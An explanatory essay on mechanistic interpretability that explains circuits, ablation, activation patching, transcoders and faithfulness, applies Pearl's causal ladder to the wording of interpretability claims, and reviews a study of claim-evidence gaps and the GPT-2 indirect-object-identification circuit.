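# What an interpretability paper may claim about a model's mechanisms

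## What circuits, faithfulness and replacement models are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training text, but they don't write the steps it follows. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts the text well. Anyone with access to the weights can look at them, but how the model computes its output is not obvious from the numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

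Papers in this field make claims such as "this attention head copies the name" or "the model uses this circuit to compare years". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are claims about causes inside the network. It adds that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" mean different things in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. Readers therefore need to know what each word can mean before judging whether the evidence supports a claim.

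### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each token position then carries a running vector through the layers of the network, and the field calls this vector the residual stream. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. For one position in one layer:

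$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and $\text{attn}_h$ is the output of head $h$, which also depends on earlier tokens. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the next token's probabilities.

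Attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", a head can copy information from the position of "keys" to the position of "cabinet", where the network has to predict a verb. The MLP is a small network of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output. The residual stream at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier parts have added. A researcher can remove or replace one term in that sum and run the rest of the network as before, and most experiments in the field depend on this.

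A component is any part of a model that a researcher singles out to study, such as an attention head, an MLP or a neuron. An activation is the set of numbers that a component produces on a particular input. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. For example, a head's output at "cabinet" usually differs between "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet".

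### Circuits and the experiments that find them

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. A circuit is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output and accounts for one behaviour. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used as a standard test subject, has 32,491 edges, and Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits containing 1–2% of them. One behaviour they studied is subject–verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The circuit for agreement consists of a few hundred edges that preserve this preference when the other edges carry misleading values.

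Researchers define "circuit" in different ways. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that the term first meant directions in activation space joined by the weights between them, and that some later authors relaxed it to cover almost any subgraph of network components. Two papers can therefore both report a circuit for the same behaviour without sharing any units.

Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution and check how the behaviour changes. For instance, they can set a head's output to zero and see whether the network still prefers "are". They can instead set it to its average over many sentences, or to its value on another sentence, and the choice can change the result. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that zeros may lie outside the range of values the network normally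 produces, in which case the network can break even if the component was unimportant.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives an example with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, stores the activations from the first, and then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the stored one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that separates the two cases. The experiment does not show how the network processes what the two prompts share. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar pair about the capitals of France and Italy, where patching shows which components matter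 for the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" but not how the network determines that the answer should be a city. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

### Features and the substitutes built from them

Attention heads and MLPs are large units that are hard to interpret. Single neurons are often no easier, because one neuron tends to activate on many unrelated inputs. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that a method extracts and people then assign meanings to.

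Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a feature in GPT-2 small. They calculated from the weights which vocabulary tokens most directly increase its activation, and the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. That label is reasonable but simplifies the list, since -oglu is a Turkish ending and -chenko a Ukrainian one. Joshi and colleagues prefer to define a feature by its geometry alone and to treat any meaning as a further claim that needs its own evidence.

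A sparse autoencoder is one tool for extracting features. It is a small network that takes an activation, converts it into a long list of feature strengths of which nearly all are zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few that remain. The activation at the end of "Kowalski" might come out as a strong "Polish surname" feature plus a handful of weaker ones. A transcoder has the same shape but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so for the same name it has to predict what the MLP adds to the residual stream. In training, the two differ in one term:

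$$\text{autoencoder: } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \text{transcoder: } \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The list $z$ holds the feature strengths, $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the reconstructions, and the second term penalises using many features at once.

Chris Olah of Anthropic describes the switch from autoencoders to transcoders as a move from modelling what a network represents to modelling what it computes (*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, 2025). An autoencoder redescribes an existing activation, while a transcoder learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input and may do so by a different method. Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underrated this difference at the time. His note is informal, and he asks readers to treat it with low confidence.

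A replacement model is the original network with some of its parts swapped for substitutes of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. Their largest version predicted the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this model adds the transcoders' error back in to preserve the original MLP outputs.

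They used such a model to study why the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" leads to "DAG". The result is an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. In this graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter, and these feed a "say DAG" feature. The graph is a readable account of the replacement model, but the original network may arrive at "DAG" differently. The word "faithful" can obscure this distinction.

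### Two meanings of "faithful"

In circuit papers, faithfulness is usually about the network's outputs. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if corrupting every edge outside it doesn't change the network's behaviour on the task. They run the network on "The keys on the cabinet", replace the values on all edges outside the circuit with values from "The key on the cabinet", and check whether the network still ranks "are" above "is". The plain name for this property is behavioural faithfulness.

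Earlier research on explaining language systems used a stricter definition of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. It separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case.

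They think human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility, since a person who could see whether the explanation was correct would not need it. This limits what a common kind of evidence for features can show. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. These counts show that people can find patterns in what activates the features, but not that the original MLP computes with those features. The paper measures the transcoders' fit to the MLP separately.

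Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One that matters a great deal for circuits and replacement models is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They present it as a working assumption of the field and leave the debate about its validity for later work. Models that use the same process do make the same predictions, because the same procedure applied to the same input gives the same answer. But matching predictions don't show that two models use the same process, since ordinary computer programs can produce the same outputs by different procedures.

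Two programs can multiply whole numbers by different methods. The repeated-addition program computes 23 × 14 by adding 23 to a running total fourteen times. The long-multiplication program computes 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230, then adds them to get 322. Both programs are correct for every pair of numbers, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Checking for the intermediate values 92 and 230 does not help much either, because the running total in the repeated-addition program reaches 92 after four additions and 230 after ten.

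Changing a multiplication program's internal parts distinguishes long multiplication from repeated addition. Long multiplication relies on a table of single-digit products. If someone changes the entry for 3 × 4 from 12 to 13, the program returns 323 for 14 × 23 instead of 322. Repeated addition has no such table, so an explanation that attributed one to it would wrongly predict the same error.

The mechanism also matters for inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose the repeated-addition program's loop stops after 99 rounds. The program is still correct on all two-digit numbers, so long multiplication is still a behaviourally faithful account of it there. But for 23 × 140 it returns 2,277, while long multiplication gives 3,220.

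A circuit or replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same computation as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measure this by applying the same perturbation to the replacement model and the original and comparing the effects. Matching outputs are not enough to establish mechanistic faithfulness, because trained networks can compute in unexpected ways. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. Someone who assumed that it added and carried in the ordinary way would have predicted its correct answers but misdescribed how it produced them.

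Faithfulness in this stronger sense is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will not match the model on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and in which region of the input space. For many purposes, "It multiplies digit by digit and adds the results" is a fair description of long multiplication, though it leaves out the carrying.

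### Four questions to put to a claim

Suppose a paper states that GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects by means of a certain circuit. Four questions bring out what the sentence commits its authors to:

- Does it describe the original network or a substitute? Hanna and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 small itself. An attribution graph describes a replacement model, and Ameisen and colleagues treat such graphs as hypotheses about the original that still need testing.
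- Do the named parts suffice for the behaviour? The target that Hanna and colleagues set was a circuit that recovers at least 85% of the network's performance on the task, which can leave some of the behaviour unexplained.
- Do other explanations fit the evidence equally well? A different set of edges might pass the same test. This is the problem of identifiability, and Joshi and colleagues note that an ablation result shows the effect of that ablation without yet establishing a unique location for the behaviour.
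- On which inputs does it hold? The agreement task used 2,000 sentences with varied structures. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, yet the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed.

The wording of a claim matters most when someone outside the field acts on it. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in unseen situations. They also say that researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions. A developer who reads that a paper has found "the refusal mechanism" of a model may build a safeguard around it and expect it to hold against new attacks. If the experiment showed only that changing certain activations changed how often the model refused a fixed set of prompts, then, as Joshi and colleagues argue, it doesn't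 support the claim that the model has a single refusal mechanism or the expectation that the safeguard will hold against new attacks.

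## What a sentence about a mechanism asserts

The sentences "Refusal is decodable from layer 12", "changing layer 12 changes refusal" and "layer 12 encodes refusal" assert different things and need different evidence, though they can look like reports of the same result. Joshi and colleagues sort such sentences using the causal ladder, computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme for placing questions about causes on three levels, or rungs.

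### The three rungs

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates the ladder with questions from medicine, and each has a counterpart in a neural network:

- Association is about what goes together in data that someone has only observed. What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? Does a feature tend to be active when the model refuses a request?
- Intervention is about what happens when someone changes something. Will taking an aspirin cure a headache? Will setting a head's output to zero make the model refuse less often?
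- A counterfactual is about one case that has already happened and how it would have gone otherwise. Was it the aspirin that stopped this headache? Would the model have refused this prompt if that head's output had been zero?

Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher rung. If a feature is active whenever the model refuses, the feature may cause the refusals, or something earlier in the network may cause both. An experiment that changes the feature can distinguish these cases.

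Even an experiment can leave a counterfactual open. Suppose 60% of people who take an aspirin lose their headache within an hour, and 40% of people who take nothing do. Perhaps 40% of people recover either way and another 20% recover only with aspirin. Or perhaps 60% recover only with aspirin and the other 40% recover only without it. The trial results would be the same, but the aspirin made the difference for only a third of those who took it and recovered in the first case, and for all of them in the second.

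### Estimands and equivalence classes

A claim has a definite rung only if it is about a definite quantity. An estimand is a quantity that would answer the question of interest if someone could compute it exactly. To turn "Does this head matter for agreement?" into a question with an estimand, a researcher could ask how much the probability of "are" falls, on average over a given set of 2,000 sentences, when the head's output is replaced by its mean. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a causal query as a well-specified quantity about a network together with a distribution of inputs, where the inputs represent the behaviour that researchers want to explain. A head's importance therefore depends on the inputs, since the same head can have a large effect on arithmetic prompts and none on questions about geography.

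An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. The two multiplication programs described earlier are likewise in one equivalence class for anyone who can only compare their outputs.

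Evidence identifies an estimand if the estimand has the same value under every hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, a program could compute 23 × 14 by repeated addition or by long multiplication. Both methods return 322, so the output alone identifies the product. It does not identify how many additions the program carried out, because repeated addition needs fourteen and long multiplication needs far fewer.

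A claim can therefore go wrong in two ways. Its evidence may come from too low a rung, which Joshi and colleagues call a rung mismatch. Or the evidence may come from the right rung and still fit several explanations, which they call an identification gap.

### Refusal on each rung

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a model that refuses some requests and complies with others. For an associational study, researchers label each prompt by whether the model refused ($y=1$) or complied ($y=0$) and record the representation $h$ at one layer. They then ask whether $h$ helps to predict refusal:

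$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a label from activations. A successful probe supports the sentence "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal". For example, the layer might record that a prompt mentions explosives, while the network uses a separate route to turn that mention into a refusal. The probe would then predict refusal well from a layer that plays no part in producing it.

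For an interventional study, researchers replace $h$ with a value $\tilde{h}$ of their choosing and let the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl's notation for this is $do(h := \tilde{h})$, and the comparison is between

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y).$$

If intervening at this layer changes the refusal rate, the researchers can write that it does so under the conditions they tested. The result doesn't establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or how the model will respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.

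The counterfactual version concerns a single prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak has already succeeded. The researchers have the prompt, the activations and the harmful answer, and they look for a change to the activations that would have led to a refusal:

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) = \text{refusal}$$

If they find one, they can say that this change would have caused a refusal on this run, but they still don't know whether it would cause one on other prompts.

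In this example, the highest rung therefore yields the narrowest statement. The ladder ranks kinds of question, not how broadly the answers apply. A developer who wants to know how well a safeguard will work against next month's jailbreaks may learn more from intervening on a thousand varied prompts than from a counterfactual about one. Readers can easily forget this when interpreting a paper's verbs, because most of the words that Joshi and colleagues place on the third rung are used for general claims about a model.

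### The verbs

Few papers state an estimand, so Joshi and colleagues infer the strength of a claim from its wording. They wrote a codebook that assigns a rung to common verbs and another to common methods:

| Rung | Wording of the claim | Methods that reach this rung |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" | Probing, listing active autoencoder features, inspecting attention weights |
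| 2. Intervention | "causally affects", "mediates", "influences", "is sufficient for" | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
| 3. Counterfactual | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "performs", "stores", "controls", "the circuit" | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, uniqueness proofs |

Attention weights show how much a head draws on each earlier token. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to push the output towards, for example, politeness. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about a circuit by swapping every activation that the hypothesis implies is interchangeable and checking whether the behaviour persists.

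The claim-evidence gap is the number of rungs by which the wording exceeds the method:

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

If a paper trains a probe (rung 1) and concludes that the model "encodes" grammatical number (rung 3), the gap is two rungs. The codebook lists six recurring patterns of this kind, and the last column of the table below gives a wording for each that stays on the method's rung.

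| Method | Typical claim | Gap | Wording that fits the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | "The model encodes X" | 2 | X is decodable from these activations |
| Autoencoder features | "The model represents X" | 2 | This feature activates on inputs about X |
| Attention weights | "This head performs X" | 2 | This head attends mostly to these tokens |
| Activation patching | "This is the circuit for X" | 1 | Patching these components changes X |
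| Steering | "This direction controls X" | 1 | Adding this direction shifts the output towards X |
| Ablation | "This component is necessary for X" | 1 | Ablating this component degrades X |

Authors who use a strong verb for a mechanism often use a weaker one elsewhere in the same paper. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper that traced factual knowledge to certain components by patching and then edited the weights. The paper says that the model "stores" facts there, but elsewhere it says that the components "mediate" factual predictions, which is what the experiments showed. "Stores" suggests that the fact sits in those weights and nowhere else, though the word feels natural after a successful edit.

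Two papers are good examples of careful wording. Chaudhary and Geiger evaluated sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and reported that the autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline". Kramár and colleagues built probes to monitor Google's Gemini models and reported that some "fail to generalise". Both statements are about how well a method worked, so neither is a claim about what the model does internally.

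### How often the wording exceeds the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 papers to see how common the gaps are. The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and come from major machine-learning and language-processing conferences, their workshops, and preprints. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each paper, extracted claims word for word, and assigned each one a method rung and a claim rung. This produced 186 claims, but one rested on conceptual analysis instead of an experiment, which left 185 to score.

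Of these, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one rung and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. So 53.5% of the claims used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method allows. The 95% interval, computed by resampling whole papers because claims from the same paper are not independent, runs from about 44% to 63%.

The strong wording was almost as common elsewhere in the papers (52.9%) as in abstracts (53.3%), where authors have little room for qualifications. Joshi and colleagues read this as a sign of a habit across the field.

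The type of paper made more difference. The gap rate, averaged over papers, was 0.64 for the 16 papers on circuit discovery, 0.50 for the three that locate knowledge in a network, 0.45 for the five on benchmarks, and 0.35 for the seven on applied work such as monitoring. Applied papers tend to report whether a system worked, so they have less occasion to use words like "computes". With so few papers and no formal sampling scheme, the contrast is suggestive at best.

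The study's breakdown by method explains much of the headline figure. It places 36 claims on the associational rung, 150 on the interventional rung and none on the counterfactual rung, so every claim with a third-rung verb counted as a gap, however good the experiment was. The overall rate depends heavily on whether a few common words belong on the third rung. Only the 36 associational claims could have two-rung gaps, and 23 of them, nearly two-thirds, did. Readers should be most wary of "encodes" and "represents" in probing and feature-listing papers.

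### How far to trust the figure

Language models did almost all of the annotation. The authors had 43 claims from 12 papers checked against the original texts, and 84% needed no correction. Most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the annotator overlooked an intervention and so placed the method too low.

To test consistency, Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models classify all 186 claims with the same codebook. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Before seeing the data, they had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the claim's rung, and all seven models gave the same answer for only 34.4% of claims. Deciding what a sentence asserts was apparently harder than deciding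 what an experiment can show.

The gap rate also varies more with the choice of annotator than the reported interval indicates, because the interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling papers. Across the seven models, the rate ran from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large). Claude Opus 4.5 produced 53.5% in the original sessions, where it had search tools and human oversight, but 41.9% when it worked from one fixed prompt per claim. The seven fixed-prompt rates average about 51%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary of how these models classified the claims. The models also trained on overlapping text, including interpretability papers, and could misread claims in the same way. The authors therefore treat agreement among the models as a check on consistency, not as proof that the classifications are right.

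Under the scoring rules, "may encode" is on the same rung as "encodes", and the hedge affects only the annotator's confidence score. This probably mattered little in practice, since the annotator's notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap. A paper that writes "the circuit" in its abstract also gets no credit for acknowledging in its discussion that other circuits may exist.

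"The circuit" may also be just a name. After several pages on a set of heads, an author who writes "the circuit" may mean "the one we found", just as "the suspect" need not mean that nobody else could have done it. When the authors reran the count and excused the 12 claims whose gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. Someone with a broader idea of what is conventional would excuse more claims and get a lower rate.

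Joshi and colleagues apply their own categories inconsistently, which shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. Their codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If a probing paper concludes that "the model encodes number", the claim is therefore two rungs above its evidence by the codebook and on the same rung by the checklist. The codebook also puts "mediates" on the second rung, while a table in the main text treats "key mediator" as a third-rung claim. And the codebook places "the circuit" one rung above patching, although they explain elsewhere that the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is an identification gap without a rung mismatch.

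These conflicts make the 53.5% a less reliable measurement, but they support the authors' more modest conclusion. If specialists in causal inference can use "encodes" in two senses within one paper, a reader cannot tell from the verb alone which sense an author intends. The authors say their concern is the risk that someone, such as a policymaker who reads only the abstract, will take a sentence at face value. They say nobody should cite the 53.5% as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

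The study's design supports them, since the study compared wording with method and never tested whether any finding was correct. One of their unnamed examples is a paper that claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm a network had learned. The paper's wording was one to two rungs above its methods, yet several groups have independently replicated the result.

### Whether ablation can show that a component is necessary

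The codebook counts "necessary" as one rung too strong for an ablation. This is the most contentious of the six patterns, because many researchers treat ablation as the standard test of necessity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and names ablation as the test. It calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The test for sufficiency is to patch the component's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it.

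Heimersheim and Nanda use more guarded terms. They distinguish two directions of activation patching. In the agreement example, "The keys on the cabinet" could be the clean prompt and "The key on the cabinet" the corrupted one. In denoising, researchers run the corrupted prompt and paste in an activation from the clean run. If the preference for "are" returns, the activation is "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. In noising, they run the clean prompt and paste in an activation from the corrupted run. If the preference for "are" breaks down, the activation is "necessary to maintain" the behaviour.

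Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that reads from two others, A and B:

| | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of A and B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

When C needs only one of its two inputs, A or B, noising either one alone has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although noising both would break the behaviour.

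Real networks contain such backups. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and heads known as name movers copy the name to the output. When researchers ablate a name mover, a previously idle backup head does part of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) that the backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. If a head had been adding 10 points to the score for "Mary", ablating it would lower the score by only about 3.

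A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use the ablated component. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects this to the philosophical problem of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce an effect. Methods that remove one cause at a time will systematically miss all of these causes. Mueller also warns that causal dependence is not always transitive. Ablating one head may change a second head, and ablating the second may change the output, yet ablating the first may leave the output unchanged.

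A strong ablation effect is informative, but only about the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that a feature whose removal destroys a behaviour was necessary under those conditions, though another feature might compensate on different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise treats necessity and sufficiency as relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

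The word "sufficient" requires the same care. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to both words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's activation brings "Prize" back, but the neuron could not have produced "Prize" without the head, because the restored activation already reflects the head's copying. The test also doesn't meet the overview's definition, which requires that only the one component be active, because the rest of the network is still running.

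A patch can produce the behaviour by a route the network does not normally use. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), activation patching assumes, among other things, that the patch does not switch on a dormant parallel circuit.

Joshi and colleagues object to "necessary" for a different reason. A patching or ablation experiment on a component $S$ usually reports an average over many prompts:

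$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde{h}_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

They regard necessity as a claim about a particular prompt, namely that the output would have been different without $S$:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, which they illustrate with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Suppose the question is what the model would have answered if layer 5 had held its activation for "The Colosseum is in". The first step, abduction, is to infer from the actual run which unobserved factors led to "Paris". The second, action, is to replace the activation, and the third, prediction, is to run the model forward with those factors held fixed. In their view, ordinary patching performs the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require.

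For a single prompt, this seems too strict. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a head, whereas a trial cannot settle whether aspirin cured a particular headache, because nobody can both take the aspirin and not take it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a network has no internal randomness, so a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention always give the same activations and output. *The Hydra Effect* treats the network's graph of computations as its causal graph. That leaves nothing to infer by abduction, since the prompt and the weights determine everything else. (If the claim is about a randomly sampled word, the researcher must also hold the random draw fixed.) An ablation can therefore directly check a counterfactual such as "Without this head, the model would not have answered 'Mary' here." Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is still an open question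 when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

The disagreement is also partly over the word "counterfactual". In his 2024 paper, Mueller used "counterfactual interventions" for the field's ordinary experiments, following a philosophical tradition in which any claim about causes is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The paper he co-wrote with Joshi uses the word in Pearl's narrower sense.

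They are still right that researchers should specify what they hold fixed. In the name-mover example, ablating the head lowers the score for "Mary" by about 3 points if later heads can change in response, and by about 10 if the researcher freezes them at their original outputs. Both numbers are correct, so if a paper reports only that the head is "necessary", readers have to guess which experiment supports the claim.

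Rerunning the prompt also does not help test counterfactuals about concepts, such as "the model would have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful". The network's graph has no node labelled "recognises harm", so researchers first have to propose which activations amount to recognising harm and then support that proposal with evidence.

The codebook also uses "necessary" in an even stronger sense. Its example of evidence from a necessity test is "No alternative achieves same behaviour". An ablation cannot show that no other part of the network could do the same job, and the backup heads are a case where another part does much of it. Joshi and colleagues, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommend running both noising and denoising. An author who has done so can write that corrupting a head's output broke the preference for "are" on these sentences, with later components free to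 respond, and that restoring that output on the corrupted prompts brought the preference back.

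## Testing whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour

To test behavioural faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside a circuit and measure how much the model's output changes. They must first choose a task, a set of contrasting prompts, a metric and a type of ablation, and each choice can change the score.

The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the earlier example of backup heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) set out to explain how the model picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right name here is "Mary", the one that isn't the subject of the last clause.

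### Setting up the test

"Interpretability in the Wild" uses sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For contrast, it also uses the same templates filled with three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar, but no name occurs twice, so neither "Anna" nor "Peter" is clearly the right answer.

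The metric was the logit difference, here the model's score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three different names from the same template. The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that the head is outputting a name, and removes whatever varies, such as which name it is. An average over the original IOI sentences would have removed too little, because one name occurs twice in all of them and the average would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

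### The heads and their roles

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which swaps in a head's output from another prompt but only along chosen routes, so it can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, sorted into seven classes:

| Class | Assigned role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name |
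| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

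Together, the heads are supposed to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the remaining one. The evidence for the individual roles comes from separate experiments on what the heads attend to and copy, and a faithfulness score does not test those roles.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap between them:

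$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's score. But the researchers ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The result therefore applies to the 26 heads working together with the model's MLPs.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one has a perfectly faithful circuit but only half of the explanation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small pose the same problem. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They added the eight most influential backup heads to the circuit.

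Their completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. If researchers remove the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and from the model, the two should still behave alike:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the example with two identical circuits, let $K$ be the entire circuit the researcher found. Removing $K$ leaves nothing of that circuit, but the model still answers correctly using the other one, so the gap is large.

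Checking every $K$ is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then built sets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually could not interpret them.

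Minimality asks whether every component $v$ in the circuit contributes something. For each one there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components such that removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ should be large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

The set $K$ is needed because a backup head looks useless until the heads it backs up are removed. Every component in the IOI circuit passed, but the threshold was low, and some components changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

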